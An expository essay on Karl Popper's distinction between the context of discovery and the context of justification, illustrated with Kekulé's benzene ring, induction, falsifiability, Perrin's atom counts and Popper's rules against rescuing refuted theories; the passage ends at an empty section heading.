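# Popper on Discovery and Justification: Free Speculation and Strict Tests in Science

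## How a theory arose and whether it holds up

Philosophers of science commonly distinguish the *context of discovery*, which covers how people come to think of a theory, from the *context of justification*, which covers whether the theory stands up to logic and evidence. Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher, built his account of science on this distinction. He held that scientists may reach a theory by any route, including metaphysical speculation, by which he meant ideas that no possible observation could refute. Once they have stated the theory, they must test it strictly. The logical positivists, whom Popper opposed on much else, made a similar distinction. Some later philosophers have replied that discovery has its own logic, and others that nobody can separate the two contexts. The debate has resumed over string theory, which physicists have developed for decades without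 a decisive test.

One example is the German chemist August Kekulé's theory of benzene, whose molecule has six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms. In January 1865 he proposed that the carbon atoms form a closed chain, or ring. At a celebration in Berlin in 1890, he said the idea had come to him while he was dozing by the fire in Ghent. He saw atoms twisting like snakes, and one of the snakes seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out the consequences.

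The dream of the snake is not evidence for the theory. The historian Alan Rocke points out in *It Began with a Daydream* (2015) that a chemist of the time could draw more than 200 structures with benzene's formula. The hard part was to use evidence to defend one of them, and that evidence came from counting isomers, compounds that have the same atoms in different arrangements. If the six positions on the ring are all alike, replacing one hydrogen atom with something else gives the same compound whichever atom is replaced. Replacing two gives three possible compounds, because the replacements can be side by side, separated by one position, or opposite each other. By 1864 chemists were finding this pattern, with one form of benzene, one form of each compound with a single replacement, and generally three forms of each compound with two.

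Kekulé's daydream, if it happened as he told it, probably dates from early 1862, when the evidence was against a ring. Chemists then believed that benzene came in two forms and had a relative with only five carbon atoms. Rocke judges that no ring hypothesis could have survived those supposed facts, but research in 1863 and 1864 showed that they were wrong. This research made a hopeless idea promising, though the idea's origin had not changed.

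Historians have also doubted whether the daydream happened, and one scholar has called Kekulé a fraud. Rocke is inclined to believe him, but grants that nobody can document a private mental event. The isomer counts are the same whether or not he had the daydream, and Kekulé himself seems to have understood this. In an 1890 passage that Hafner (1979) quotes in *August Kekulé*, he urged his fellow chemists to learn to dream, but not to publish their dreams until they had examined them while awake.

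Logicians call the mistake of confusing these two questions the *genetic fallacy*. According to *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002), the term dates from the 1920s or 1930s and at first meant confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with its history. Logicians now apply it to beliefs of any kind. In one of Klement's examples, a politician adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her motive may lower our opinion of her, but it does not show that the position is wrong, just as a noble motive would not show that it is right. A belief's truth depends on its content, so the belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is there, no matter who holds it or why.

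Still, origins are sometimes evidence. If someone believes that the cat is on the mat because she sees it there in broad daylight from a few feet away, that is a good reason to think the belief true. Klement finds that such reasoning works far better in favour of a belief than against it. An origin suggests that a belief is false only if the process that produced it is wrong more often than right, and such processes are rare. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes or no at random, is right half the time. According to Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, philosophers who separate the two contexts would also require someone to establish independently that a given sort of causal history bears on truth before counting it for or against a belief. No one has established this for dozing by a fire as a way of finding molecular structures, so Kekulé's story gives no reason to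 accept or doubt the ring.

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his main book on science, Popper used Immanuel Kant's Latin names for two kinds of question. *Quid facti?* ("what happened?") covers questions of fact, such as how a new idea occurs to someone, which Popper left to psychology. *Quid juris?* ("by what right?") covers questions of justification or validity: whether a statement can be justified, whether it is testable, and whether it depends logically on other statements or contradicts them.

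### From methods of finding to tests of consequences

Earlier writers on scientific method had little reason to separate the question of how a theory arose from the question of whether it holds up. In the early seventeenth century, Francis Bacon set out a procedure for learning the most general properties of matter. The investigator collects observations and experimental facts in tables, evaluates the tables, and refines the first results with further experiments. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* article explains, Bacon thought these steps led to secure knowledge, so an investigator who had followed them needed no separate proof. Isaac Newton similarly wanted to deduce propositions from phenomena. He thought propositions reached in this way were more secure than those that rest on successful predictions, though he claimed only moral certainty for them, which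 is less than absolute certainty.

Philosophers now call such methods *generative*, because a result gets its support from the way the investigator generates it from the phenomena. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens, Newton's contemporary, described a different method, in which the investigator proposes a hypothesis, derives what would follow if it were true, and compares those consequences with observation and experiment. The historian of philosophy Larry Laudan finds that this consequence-based method, also known as the method of hypothesis, had few proponents between 1700 and 1850 but then became the orthodoxy of the twentieth century.

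The reversal matters because, if all of a theory's support comes from its consequences, a proposal based on careful observations starts with no more support than one from a daydream. The astronomer John Herschel came close to saying so in 1830, when he wrote that we need not be scrupulous about how we reach a general fact, provided that we verify it carefully afterwards. He thought that the mind leaps to a cause or law at the least hint of an analogy between a few phenomena, and for a time neglects everything else. Scientists then have to test the conclusion on many more cases.

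William Whewell, in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* (1840), went further and divided discovery into steps. The first is an idea that no rule can supply, which Whewell called "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin" in *Novum Organon Renovatum* (1858), a later version of part of the same work. The discoverer then makes the idea precise and uses it to bind scattered facts together, which Whewell called *colligation*. Johannes Kepler, for example, found one law connecting the planets' distances from the sun with the times they take to go round it, which had until then been separate numbers. Whewell compared the facts to pearls that need someone to provide the string. The last step is to verify the idea.

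Whewell again used Kepler to illustrate "happy thoughts", since Kepler had left a record of his failures. Kepler tried nineteen hypotheses about the motion of Mars, and calculated the results of each, before he settled on the ellipse. One of Whewell's examples of verification uses strings of the same length, stretched by weights of 1, 4, 9 and 16. According to theory, the pitches will rise by an octave, then a fifth, then a fourth. Anyone with a decent ear can check this without knowing how the theorist arrived at the rule.

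For Whewell, a happy thought took preparation as well as luck. Thousands of people had watched things fall, but only Newton extended the thought to the moon and planets. The apple, if there was one, set off a line of thought he was already prepared to follow. Whewell also used "discovery" to cover invention, development and verification, and he held that a colligation, properly done, already gives a theory some support. This puts him closer to Bacon than his talk of happy thoughts suggests. Most later philosophers used "discovery" more narrowly, some for the happy thought alone and others for the thought and its development. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this difference in usage led to much of the twentieth-century argument over whether philosophers have anything to say about discovery.

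### The problem of induction

The turn to consequences stems from an old difficulty about getting from observations to laws. Ward sorts arguments by the standard they have to meet. In a good *deductive* argument, true premises make the conclusion certain, as in "All swans are white; this bird is a swan; so this bird is white." In a good *inductive* argument, true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. The kind of induction that matters here goes from observed cases to a general law. A *hypothesis* is a statement that someone puts forward tentatively, before having good grounds to accept it.

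Popper argues that seeing only white swans, however many, does not prove that all swans are white, because the next one may be black. Laws of nature are also universal statements, but we can observe only particular cases. The *problem of induction* is the question of whether anything justifies the step from observed cases to a law. Popper, like Kant before him, credits the problem to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume.

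Popper argues that the inference cannot be repaired by adding a *principle of induction*, a premise that licenses the step from many cases to all, because that principle would itself need support. It cannot be a truth of logic, since one can deny it without contradiction. If it rests on experience, such as the past success of such steps, then it is itself a universal statement drawn from particular cases. Justifying it would require a second principle of induction, the second would require a third, and so on without end. Kant tried to avoid this regress by treating the principle as valid *a priori*, that is, independently of experience, an attempt Popper considered ingenious but unsuccessful.

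Claiming only that the white swans make the law probable does not help either. Some principle must still justify the step from "these swans were white" to "all swans are probably white", and that principle needs justification too.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who treated induction as the basis of all science, was not persuaded. In a passage from 1930 that Popper quotes, he argued that without the principle of induction science could no longer tell its theories from a poet's inventions. He added that the whole of science accepts the principle and that nobody seriously doubts it in everyday life. Popper replied that the whole of science might be wrong. Kant had separated questions of fact from questions of justification, and scientists' reliance on induction is a fact that doesn't settle Hume's question of whether they are entitled to rely on it. Reichenbach's other point is harder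 to dismiss, because anyone who gives up induction needs another way to explain what distinguishes a physical theory from a fable. Popper accepted this and proposed tests that use only deduction and begin after somebody has put a theory forward.

### Vienna and Berlin around 1930

Popper was at the time an unlikely person to be responding to Hume. He had taken his doctorate in 1928 under the psychologist Karl Bühler, with a dissertation on method in the psychology of thinking, and had qualified as a schoolteacher. Watkins (1997), in *Karl Raimund Popper*, writes that Popper's interests were moving from the psychology of scientific inquiry to its logic. His quarrel with induction arose partly from that move, since he blamed the belief in inductive logic largely on a confusion of psychological questions with logical ones.

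Popper argued mostly with members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists around Moritz Schlick, one of his doctoral examiners. They wanted a philosophy that took its standards from logic and the empirical sciences, and they formed the core of what later writers call logical positivism. Popper went to the seminar of one member, Rudolf Carnap, in about 1929. Another, Herbert Feigl, encouraged him to write a book, and several members read and discussed the typescript. Popper remained outside the Circle but was close enough to it that Otto Neurath, a member, called him its "official opposition".

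Reichenbach helped found a sister group in Berlin, whose members preferred the name logical empiricists. He went into exile after the Nazis came to power. *Experience and Prediction* (1938), one of the first books he wrote in English, contains a long defence of induction against Hume and, almost in passing, the two phrases that remained in use, "context of discovery" and "context of justification".

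Credit for the distinction depends on whether one means the idea or the words. Popper separated questions of fact (*Tatsachenfragen*) from questions of validity (*Geltungsfragen*) in *Logik der Forschung*, which came out in Vienna in the autumn of 1934. Its title page is dated 1935, as the translators of the English edition, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), note, and this accounts for some of the confusion over dates. In a 1935 letter to the philosophical journal *Erkenntnis*, Reichenbach used the terms *Auffindungsverfahren* (procedures of finding) and *Rechtfertigungsverfahren* (procedures of justifying). The English labels "context of discovery" and "context of justification" followed in 1938. Aufrecht (2018) sets out this chronology in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* and adds that the two men were corresponding about these ideas at the time, so some overlap is unsurprising.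 They did not mean quite the same thing by the distinction, and neither was the first to draw one of this kind, as Whewell's book shows.

Few philosophers who distinguish discovery from justification mean that the first must finish before the second starts, though the labels can give that impression. Aufrecht quotes a formulation by Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer that avoids this impression, which is that we can always ask both how someone came to accept a claim and whether it is justified.

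Kekulé's work went back and forth in this way for years. His 1865 paper was hesitant. That spring he set his laboratory to look for facts that would prove or disprove the theory, and in 1866 he published a much fuller case for it. He also knew its weaknesses. His ring had alternating single and double bonds, but the double bonds did not behave as they do in other compounds. Worse, two replacements on neighbouring carbon atoms might have either a single or a double bond between them, so chemists might expect two slightly different compounds where the evidence called for one. In 1872 Kekulé suggested that the single and double bonds rapidly change places, which makes all six positions alike. The problem with the evidence had led him to a new idea, which then had to be tested too. Chemists went on proposing adjustments and rivals until the 1930s, when quantum mechanics gave them a different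 account of the bonds, though they kept the ring.

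## Popper's view that inventing theories has no rules

Popper gives barely two pages of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* to how people come up with theories, in a section called "Elimination of Psychologism". *Psychologism* here means treating questions of logic as questions about how people think. Popper writes that the act of conceiving a theory seems to him "neither to call for logical analysis nor to be susceptible of it". He compares a scientific theory to a musical theme or a dramatic conflict, and thinks logicians have nothing to examine until somebody has formulated the theory.

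The quoted sentence first claims that inventing a theory does not call for logical analysis, so logicians can do their work without studying it. This follows from the difference between asking how a theory arose and asking whether it holds up. The sentence also makes a bolder claim, that invention is not susceptible of logical analysis, so logicians who did study it would find no logic there. Popper's own view, "for what it is worth", is that there is no logical method of having new ideas and no way to reconstruct the process logically afterwards. He says every discovery contains "an irrational element", or a "creative intuition" in the sense of the French philosopher Henri Bergson.

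Popper supports this view with Albert Einstein's 1918 address for the physicist Max Planck's sixtieth birthday. Einstein said that physicists should search above all for highly universal laws from which they can deduce a picture of the world. He said that no logical path leads to these laws, and that physicists reach them only by intuition, which rests on something like an intellectual love (*Einfühlung*) of the objects of experience. Another translator rendered the German word as "sympathetic understanding". Popper finds similar ideas in the chemist Justus von Liebig, who attacked Bacon's inductive method in 1865. Einstein's remark is good evidence of how he saw his own work, but it does not prove that a logical path is impossible. *Einfühlung* also suggests long familiarity with the phenomena more than sudden inspiration.

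Popper adds that the arguments of his book do not depend on this opinion, and he is nearly right. If someone devised a method that fairly often produced successful theories, its results would still need testing, so Popper's account of testing would stand. But if the method never failed, following it would prove the theory, as Bacon hoped, and tests would be pointless. Popper therefore has to rule out infallible methods, and he relies on his argument against induction to do so. A reader can reject the "irrational element" without affecting the book's arguments.

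Some philosophers wanted a *rational reconstruction* of discovery, a logically ordered substitute for the thinking that led to a result. Popper refuses to attempt one for the moment of inspiration. He accepts one for how the scientist then judges, alters or rejects the inspiration, though he warns that it would give only a "logical skeleton" of the testing. Invention, in Popper's sense, is therefore only the arrival of a new hypothesis, and testing can begin in private. Kepler was already testing when he worked out what each of his nineteen hypotheses implied for the motion of Mars, even if nobody else had seen them.

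### From psychology to logic

Popper spent several years as a psychologist before he left the study of invention to psychologists. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper (1976) describes his 1928 dissertation as a hasty, last-minute affair. He had planned it as the introduction to a longer psychological work, which he never finished. Sturm's *Bühler and Popper* reports that the dissertation opposes Schlick's physicalism about psychology, roughly the view that psychology should ultimately become part of physics. Popper also tried to extend Bühler's approach, which owed much to Kant, to the psychology of thinking.

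Popper had also read Otto Selz, a German psychologist who held that people solve problems by directed steps, whereas earlier psychologists had described only chains of association. So he knew that a psychology of discovery was possible when he excluded the subject from logic. At Popper's oral examination, Bühler asked him nothing about psychology and encouraged him to talk about the logic of science.

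Popper recalls that he "put two and two together" only after his doctorate, when he saw that he could give up induction because he had long had a better way of telling science from non-science. But Gattei (2004), in *Karl Popper's Philosophical Breakthrough*, finds that Popper's early unpublished writings were inductivist, and dates the change to 1929, when he wrote a thesis on geometry to qualify as a teacher. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point outside it. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had worked out consistent geometries with no such parallels, or many, and mathematics alone cannot determine which geometry fits physical space. According to Gattei, Popper began to doubt induction while thinking about this gap between mathematical constructions and the world. Manuscripts from the time are better evidence of his views than a memoir written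 four decades later. By Popper's own standard, though, how he came to his view doesn't count for or against it, and the view still needs an argument.

### Why data do not dictate a law

Popper's opening chapter contains the parts of the argument, though not in one place. Suppose someone drops a ball and measures how far it has fallen after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. In suitable units the distances are 1, 4 and 9, so the obvious law is d = t², where d is the distance and t the time. This law goes beyond the measurements, since it covers every moment of the fall and every other ball.

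The same measurements also fit the law

d = t² + k(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

for any value of k, because the added term is zero at each of the three times. The laws differ at 4 seconds, where the distance is 16 if k is 0, 22 if k is 1, and 10 if k is −1. A fourth measurement of 16 would leave only k = 0. But anyone can then multiply the added term by (t − 4), and infinitely many laws fit all four measurements. More data will eliminate more laws and always leave infinitely many. Popper makes the point more generally when he writes of a presumably infinite number of "logically possible worlds", of which science tries to describe the one we experience.

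Scientists cannot choose among these laws by deduction, because the conclusion of a valid deduction never contains more information than its premises. They could choose by induction only with a principle of induction, which Popper thinks nobody can justify. The data and logic together therefore do not determine the law, so someone has to propose it.

This argument is sound, but it excludes only infallible rules of discovery, which is less than Popper's talk of an irrational element suggests. One could always choose the simplest polynomial that fits the data, meaning the one with the lowest power of t. That rule picks out t², and applying it takes no inspiration. The law it picks might still be false, since the fourth measurement might not fit the pattern of the first three. Later philosophers have replied to Popper that fallible rules of this kind exist.

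The example of the ball supports the claim that no method guarantees discoveries. This is easily confused with the claim that logic does not study discovery. The second claim needs a further premise, that logic deals only with relations between statements that somebody has already formulated. A philosopher who thinks logic also covers fallible reasoning could agree that no method guarantees discoveries and still look for a logic of discovery.

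The remaining claim is that nothing is forbidden in discovery. If a theory's origin has no bearing on whether it passes its tests, no origin can disqualify it. This would be true even if someone invented an excellent method of discovery, since a chemist who ignored the method and dreamed up the right structure would still be right. But the claim is only about which ideas may be tested, not which are worth a laboratory's time.

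### The place of metaphysics

If theories can come from anywhere, something other than their origin has to distinguish science from speculation. Many philosophers relied on induction for this, so Popper considers the most serious objection he is likely to meet to be that rejecting induction leaves no way to tell the two apart. He replies that induction never distinguished them well, and proposes that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some observation could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this condition, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not. Applying the condition requires knowing what a statement rules out, but not who thought of it or why.

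As Popper reads them, the positivists wanted to show that metaphysics is nonsense, not just to separate it from science. They therefore counted a statement as meaningful only if it could be reduced to simple statements of experience. Popper objects that laws of nature cannot be reduced in this way either, since they cover endless unobserved cases, so the positivists' criterion makes natural science meaningless along with metaphysics. His own criterion separates two kinds of meaningful statement, scientific and metaphysical, and he allows that a metaphysical statement can even be true.

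This view allows Popper to find some good in metaphysics. He says it is undeniable that some metaphysical ideas have obstructed science and that others, such as speculative atomism, have helped it. He is also "inclined to think" that discovery is psychologically impossible without faith in ideas that are purely speculative and sometimes quite hazy, though he calls such faith "completely unwarranted" from the point of view of science.

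One good example is enough to show that metaphysics has sometimes helped. The claim about faith is much harder to support because it covers every discovery, and Popper supports it only by citing essays by Planck and Einstein. Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays in 1895 after noticing an unexpected glow on a screen, and it is not obvious what hazy speculation he needed to believe. Popper could answer that Röntgen at least believed the glow had a lawful explanation, and he does describe faith in laws as metaphysical in the last section of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. But nearly every scientist has that faith, so on this reading we learn little from the claim about speculative ideas in particular.

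Popper names no obstructive ideas in this passage and gives no way to recognise them in advance. This is a reason not to ban metaphysics from discovery, since a ban would have excluded atomism too. He treats his own philosophy the same way, admitting that "value judgments and predilections" guided him to his criterion and asking readers to judge it by its consequences, especially how well it clarifies problems about knowledge.

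### Atoms, from doctrine to measurement

In the fifth century BC, the Greek philosopher Democritus taught that everything consists of atoms moving in empty space. He could not say how much an atom weighed or how many there were in a drop of water, so no observation could count against his doctrine, which made it metaphysical in Popper's sense. If someone looked closely and saw only smooth matter, the atoms might still have been too small to see.

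In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton assigned a relative weight to the atoms of each element. If he was right, when two elements form different compounds, the weights of one that combine with a fixed weight of the other should be in simple ratios. Twelve grams of carbon, for example, combine with 16 grams of oxygen in carbon monoxide and twice as much, 32 grams, in carbon dioxide. Chemists could test such ratios, but they could also accept them and still regard atoms as a convenient fiction. According to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, an idea becomes scientific only when experiments can decide between it and some rival. Dalton's ratios did not decide between atoms and continuous matter that happens to combine in fixed proportions.

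Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in water, made it possible to decide whether water is continuous or made of molecules. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far the grains should drift if water molecules keep striking them. From 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin tested this prediction and a related one, that the grains should behave like huge molecules and thin out with height, as air does. If water were continuous and at rest, grains denser than water would sink to the bottom and stay there.

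Perrin used grains of gamboge, a yellow resin used in watercolour paints, and counted them at different heights under a microscope. In one series, the grains had a radius of 0.212 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The numbers of grains at 5, 35, 65 and 95 micrometres above the bottom were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. Under the theory, each rise of 30 micrometres should divide the number by the same factor. A factor of just under 2.1 gives 100, 48, 23 and 11.

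These counts lead to an estimate of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. For air, which is a mixture, the amount is about 29 grams. In round figures, the calculation goes like this:

1. At a constant temperature, air thins by half about every 6 kilometres. The grains thinned by about half every 30 micrometres, a distance 200 million times shorter.
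2. The heavier a particle is, the faster its numbers fall with height. A grain in water must therefore weigh about 200 million times as much as an average molecule of air.
3. After subtracting the buoyancy of the water, each grain weighed about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams. A molecule of air then weighs about 4 × 10⁻²³ grams.
4. Dividing 29 grams by that weight gives about 7 × 10²³ molecules.

The agreement between methods was far more convincing than any single estimate, since a false theory can also yield a number. In his book *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed more than a dozen determinations of Avogadro's number, based on phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. They ranged from about 6 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.022 × 10²³. If molecules did not exist, there would be no reason for these results to agree. The German chemist Wilhelm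 Ostwald, long a leading opponent of atomism, had accepted atoms by 1909.

The atoms that Perrin helped to establish differed from those of Democritus, who thought atoms were indivisible. Physicists had known since 1897 that atoms contain smaller particles, electrons. The speculative doctrine had given scientists an idea to work on, and they changed it as they made it testable. Atomism is an example chosen with hindsight, so it does not show how many speculative ideas failed, but it does show that an untestable idea can be useful to science. Popper later called such ideas metaphysical research programmes and gave more thought to how scientists can assess them.

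### Bold ideas and the sources of knowledge

In the last section of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper compares ideas to particles suspended in a fluid. Testable science is the layer that has settled at the bottom, and as it thickens it may reach ideas that once floated far above it. His examples of such ideas include atomism, the old theory that light consists of particles, and the motion of the earth, which Bacon had dismissed as fictitious. In the preface to the English edition he adds speculations about forces and fields, from William Gilbert and Newton to Michael Faraday and Einstein.

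Physics has tended to move from less general theories to more general ones, which looks like induction. If scientists were free to invent any theory, they could have started with the most general one. Popper answers that people propose theories of every degree of generality all the time. Those too far from the science of their day yield no new predictions that anyone can test, so they remain metaphysical for now. Scientists can usually test only the theories that respond to their current problems. The order therefore comes from testing and tells us little about how people think of theories.

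Bacon complained that people approach nature with "anticipations" that are rash and premature. Popper accepts this description but considers it a merit. "Bold ideas, unjustified anticipations, and speculative thought" are, he writes, our only means of interpreting nature. Observation cannot replace them, because an experimenter needs an idea to decide what to look for. But Popper adds that people who will not risk having their ideas refuted "do not take part in the scientific game".

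In *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, a lecture to the British Academy, Popper (1960) extended this view from scientific theories to knowledge in general. Empiricists such as Bacon had made observation the ultimate source of knowledge, while rationalists such as René Descartes had chosen the intellect. Popper thought both were mistaken to replace the authority of Aristotle and the Bible with a new authority. Although Descartes based his physics on ideas that he found clear and distinct, much of it was wrong. Popper instead welcomed every source and every suggestion, but treated none as an authority.

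Popper illustrates this with a report in *The Times* that the prime minister is returning to London early. Someone who doubts it could try to trace it to its source. If the editor says that a call came from the prime minister's office, the doubter can ask who took the call and how he recognized the voice. Every witness relies on knowledge of people, places and language that he did not get from observing this event, so each answer raises new questions. The doubter could more easily telephone a friend in the prime minister's office and ask whether the report is true. Likewise, people who doubt a scientific experiment usually repeat it rather than cross-examine the witnesses. Popper makes an exception for history, where testing a claim generally means going back to the sources.

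The friend in the office is also a source. Telephoning him is a good check because he is well placed to know and does not depend on the newspaper, and both reasons concern where his information comes from. Popper himself says that some papers in the *Physical Review* have more authority on a problem in physics than an article in *The Times*. His slogan is therefore best read as denying that any source is beyond criticism. It does not follow that all sources are equally reliable, or that we can always check a claim without considering who made it.

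Popper wanted to replace the question "What are the best sources of our knowledge?" with "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" Similarly, in political philosophy he replaced the question of who should rule with that of how to limit the damage bad rulers can do. In both cases he gave up the search for something we can trust completely and asked how to correct mistakes. He thought intuition and imagination were indispensable because most theories come from them, but that most of those theories are false. A strong feeling of inspiration does not make a theory more likely to survive criticism.

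In the lecture, Popper also says more about where ideas come from than he did in the 1934 book. He calls tradition by far the most important source of knowledge, apart from what is inborn, because we learn most things from other people and from books. Knowledge cannot start from nothing, and it advances mainly when someone modifies what earlier people thought. Even a chance find in archaeology usually matters because it changes an existing theory. A new theory is still a guess on this account, but usually one made by someone who knows the problem and the earlier attempts to solve it.

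## Popper's rules for testing theories

To test a theory, a scientist deduces conclusions from it, then compares them with one another and with other statements. In section 3 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper distinguishes four lines of testing. A theorist can carry out the first three without new experiments or observations.

The first test checks whether the theory is consistent. A theory that contradicts itself is useless because every statement follows from it. Suppose a theory implies both that light has weight and that it has none. If light has weight, then "light has weight or the moon is made of cheese" is true, because an "or" statement is true if either half is. But the theory also implies that light has no weight, so the other half must be true and the moon is made of cheese. The same steps would prove that the moon is not made of cheese, so the theory doesn't single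 out any prediction to test.

The second line of testing is to examine the theory's logical form to determine whether it is empirical. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" fails this test. The third is to compare the theory with its rivals to determine whether it would be an advance if it survived its tests. A new theory of gravitation with the same consequences as Newton's could pass every test and still add nothing to what physicists knew.

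The fourth line of testing applies the new theory to the world. Scientists use the theory and other statements they already accept to deduce predictions, preferably ones that are easy to check. Popper wants them to choose predictions that do not follow from the current theory, especially ones that contradict it.

### Refutation without verification

A failed prediction refutes a theory by a form of inference that logicians call *modus tollens*:

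1. If theory t is true, then prediction p is true.
2. Prediction p is false.
3. Therefore theory t is false.

The law d = t² for a falling ball predicts a distance of 16 units after 4 seconds. If the ball has fallen only 10, the law is false. If it has fallen 16, the law has passed the test, but so have all the rival laws that give the same distance. The truth of a theory therefore does not follow from a true prediction, or even from a thousand of them.

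Popper calls this an asymmetry between verifying and falsifying, since a single observation can contradict a law that no number of observations could establish. He thinks this removes the difficulty Hume raised, because scientists can learn from experience by deduction alone if they learn only which theories are false.

Popper acknowledges a limitation of this inference in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. The prediction of 16 depends on the law and on the assumptions that the stopwatch is accurate, that somebody released the ball from rest and that air resistance is negligible. Modus tollens shows that the law or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. Popper says that often only the investigator's "scientific instinct" suggests which assumption is wrong. He adds that changing an assumption everyone considered harmless can lead to a decisive advance, as when Einstein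 changed the concept of simultaneity. Scientists therefore guess when they test theories as well as when they invent them, and they have to test these guesses too.

### Falsifiability and basic statements

Popper defines falsifiability using *basic statements*, which assert that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, such as "There is a black swan on this lake now." A theory is falsifiable if at least one possible basic statement contradicts it. Popper calls such statements the theory's *potential falsifiers*, and they need not be true. "All swans are white" was falsifiable even before Europeans saw black swans in Australia, because the statement about the black swan on the lake would contradict it.

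"Sea serpents exist" has no potential falsifiers, because anyone who fails to find a sea serpent may have looked in the wrong place. The statement is therefore metaphysical in Popper's sense, although capturing a single sea serpent would prove it true. Its negation, "There are no sea serpents", is falsifiable, so a metaphysical statement can have an empirical negation.

Falsifiability also comes in degrees. "It will rain here tomorrow morning" rules out more than "It will rain here tomorrow", so it is more informative and has a greater risk of being refuted. A theory's content consists only of what it rules out. Popper's example is the law that all planets move in circles. Any three positions of a planet that are not in a straight line fit some circle, so three observations that agree with the law do not support it, but a fourth could refute it.

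Popper requires a reproducible effect, rather than one stray report, to refute a theory. Someone must describe the effect in a low-level hypothesis, and that hypothesis must survive tests. For example, "There is a family of white ravens in the New York zoo" would refute "All ravens are black", because anyone can test the claim by visiting the zoo.

But basic statements are not certain either. Even "Here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone sees, because "glass" and "water" imply how the things will behave later. A doubter can test the liquid, but the result is another basic statement, which somebody can also doubt. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Jakob Fries thought this left three choices: accepting some statements dogmatically, justifying statements by other statements without end, or resting them on perception, as Fries did.

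Popper objects that only a statement can justify a statement. Seeing a swan may cause someone to accept the statement that a swan is there, but he thinks the experience justifies the statement no more than thumping the table would. Scientists stop testing when they reach statements that are easy to check and that they agree on, and they can start again if anyone raises a doubt. Accepting a basic statement is in this sense a decision, which Popper compares to a jury's verdict. The jury follows rules designed to find the truth, and the judge needs a verdict before applying the law, but the verdict does not make anything true and a higher court can overturn it. He also compares science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the building, though they have not reached solid ground.

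A critic may reply that refutation then depends on agreement, not on facts. Popper answers that scientists decide only whether to accept particular statements, that logic determines what these imply for the theory, and that scientists can reopen any decision. This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty. It is less convincing about perception, since looking at a lake is plainly a better way to find out about swans than thumping a table. Popper can say that other people who look will confirm the report. But scientists trust such reports partly because of how observers arrive at them, so the source of a basic statement matters to whether they should accept it.

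### Rules against rescuing a theory

Since a failed prediction refutes only a set of assumptions, a determined defender can save any theory. Popper took this objection from the *conventionalists*, who regarded laws of nature as human conventions. He counted the French scientists Henri Poincaré and Pierre Duhem among them. On this view, someone could define lead partly by its melting point. A sample that melted at a different temperature would then not be lead, so the law that lead melts at that temperature could never fail.

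Popper lists four ways to rescue a theory:

- add an assumption that removes the conflict;
- change a definition;
- question the experimenter's competence or honesty;
- question the theorist's, for example by claiming that a cleverer one will some day derive the awkward result from the old theory.

He grants that none of these involves a logical mistake. So nobody can tell from a theory's logical form alone whether it is empirical. The same sentences can serve as a testable law for one person and as a definition for another, depending on how each responds when observations conflict with the theory.

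Science therefore needs rules of method as well as logic. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, compares these rules to those of chess, which are conventions and not truths of logic. The supreme rule is that no other rule may protect any statement in science from falsification. One rule under it is that the game of science never ends, so anyone who declares a theory finally verified has stopped playing. Another is that scientists need a good reason to drop a theory that has survived tests, such as a failed prediction or a more testable replacement.

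The remaining rules deal with the four ways of rescuing a theory from refutation. An added assumption is acceptable only if it makes the whole system more testable, or at least no less testable. This excludes *ad hoc* assumptions, which protect the theory but add nothing independently testable. Scientists may change a definition, but they must then treat the result as a new theory and test it again. They may reject a repeatable experiment only because of counter-experiments, and they may ignore promises of future derivations. Popper does allow a few harmless excuses, such as dismissing a single measurement as a mistake when nobody can repeat it.

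These rules need a defence, since Popper regards them as proposals rather than discoveries about how scientists behave. He defends them by their results, as he does his criterion, and says that people who want a system of final certainties from science will choose other rules. He has no argument that would compel them to change their minds, but he can point out that they will never learn from experience that they were wrong.

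In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) traces his interest in such rescues to Vienna in 1919, when he was working with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper told him about a child whose case did not seem to fit. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that it was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold. He came to think that Adler could explain any behaviour. Feelings of inferiority could lead one man to drown a child to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and another to die saving a child to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue.

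In Popper's view, Adler's theory had never been testable, but Marx's theory of history became untestable because of what its defenders did. Its early versions made testable predictions about the coming revolution. When these failed, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper did not conclude that either theory was worthless. He thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology. His two examples put the burden on defenders of Adler's theory to name some behaviour that it ruled out, though they do not prove that it was compatible with everything.

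### Neptune and the contraction hypothesis

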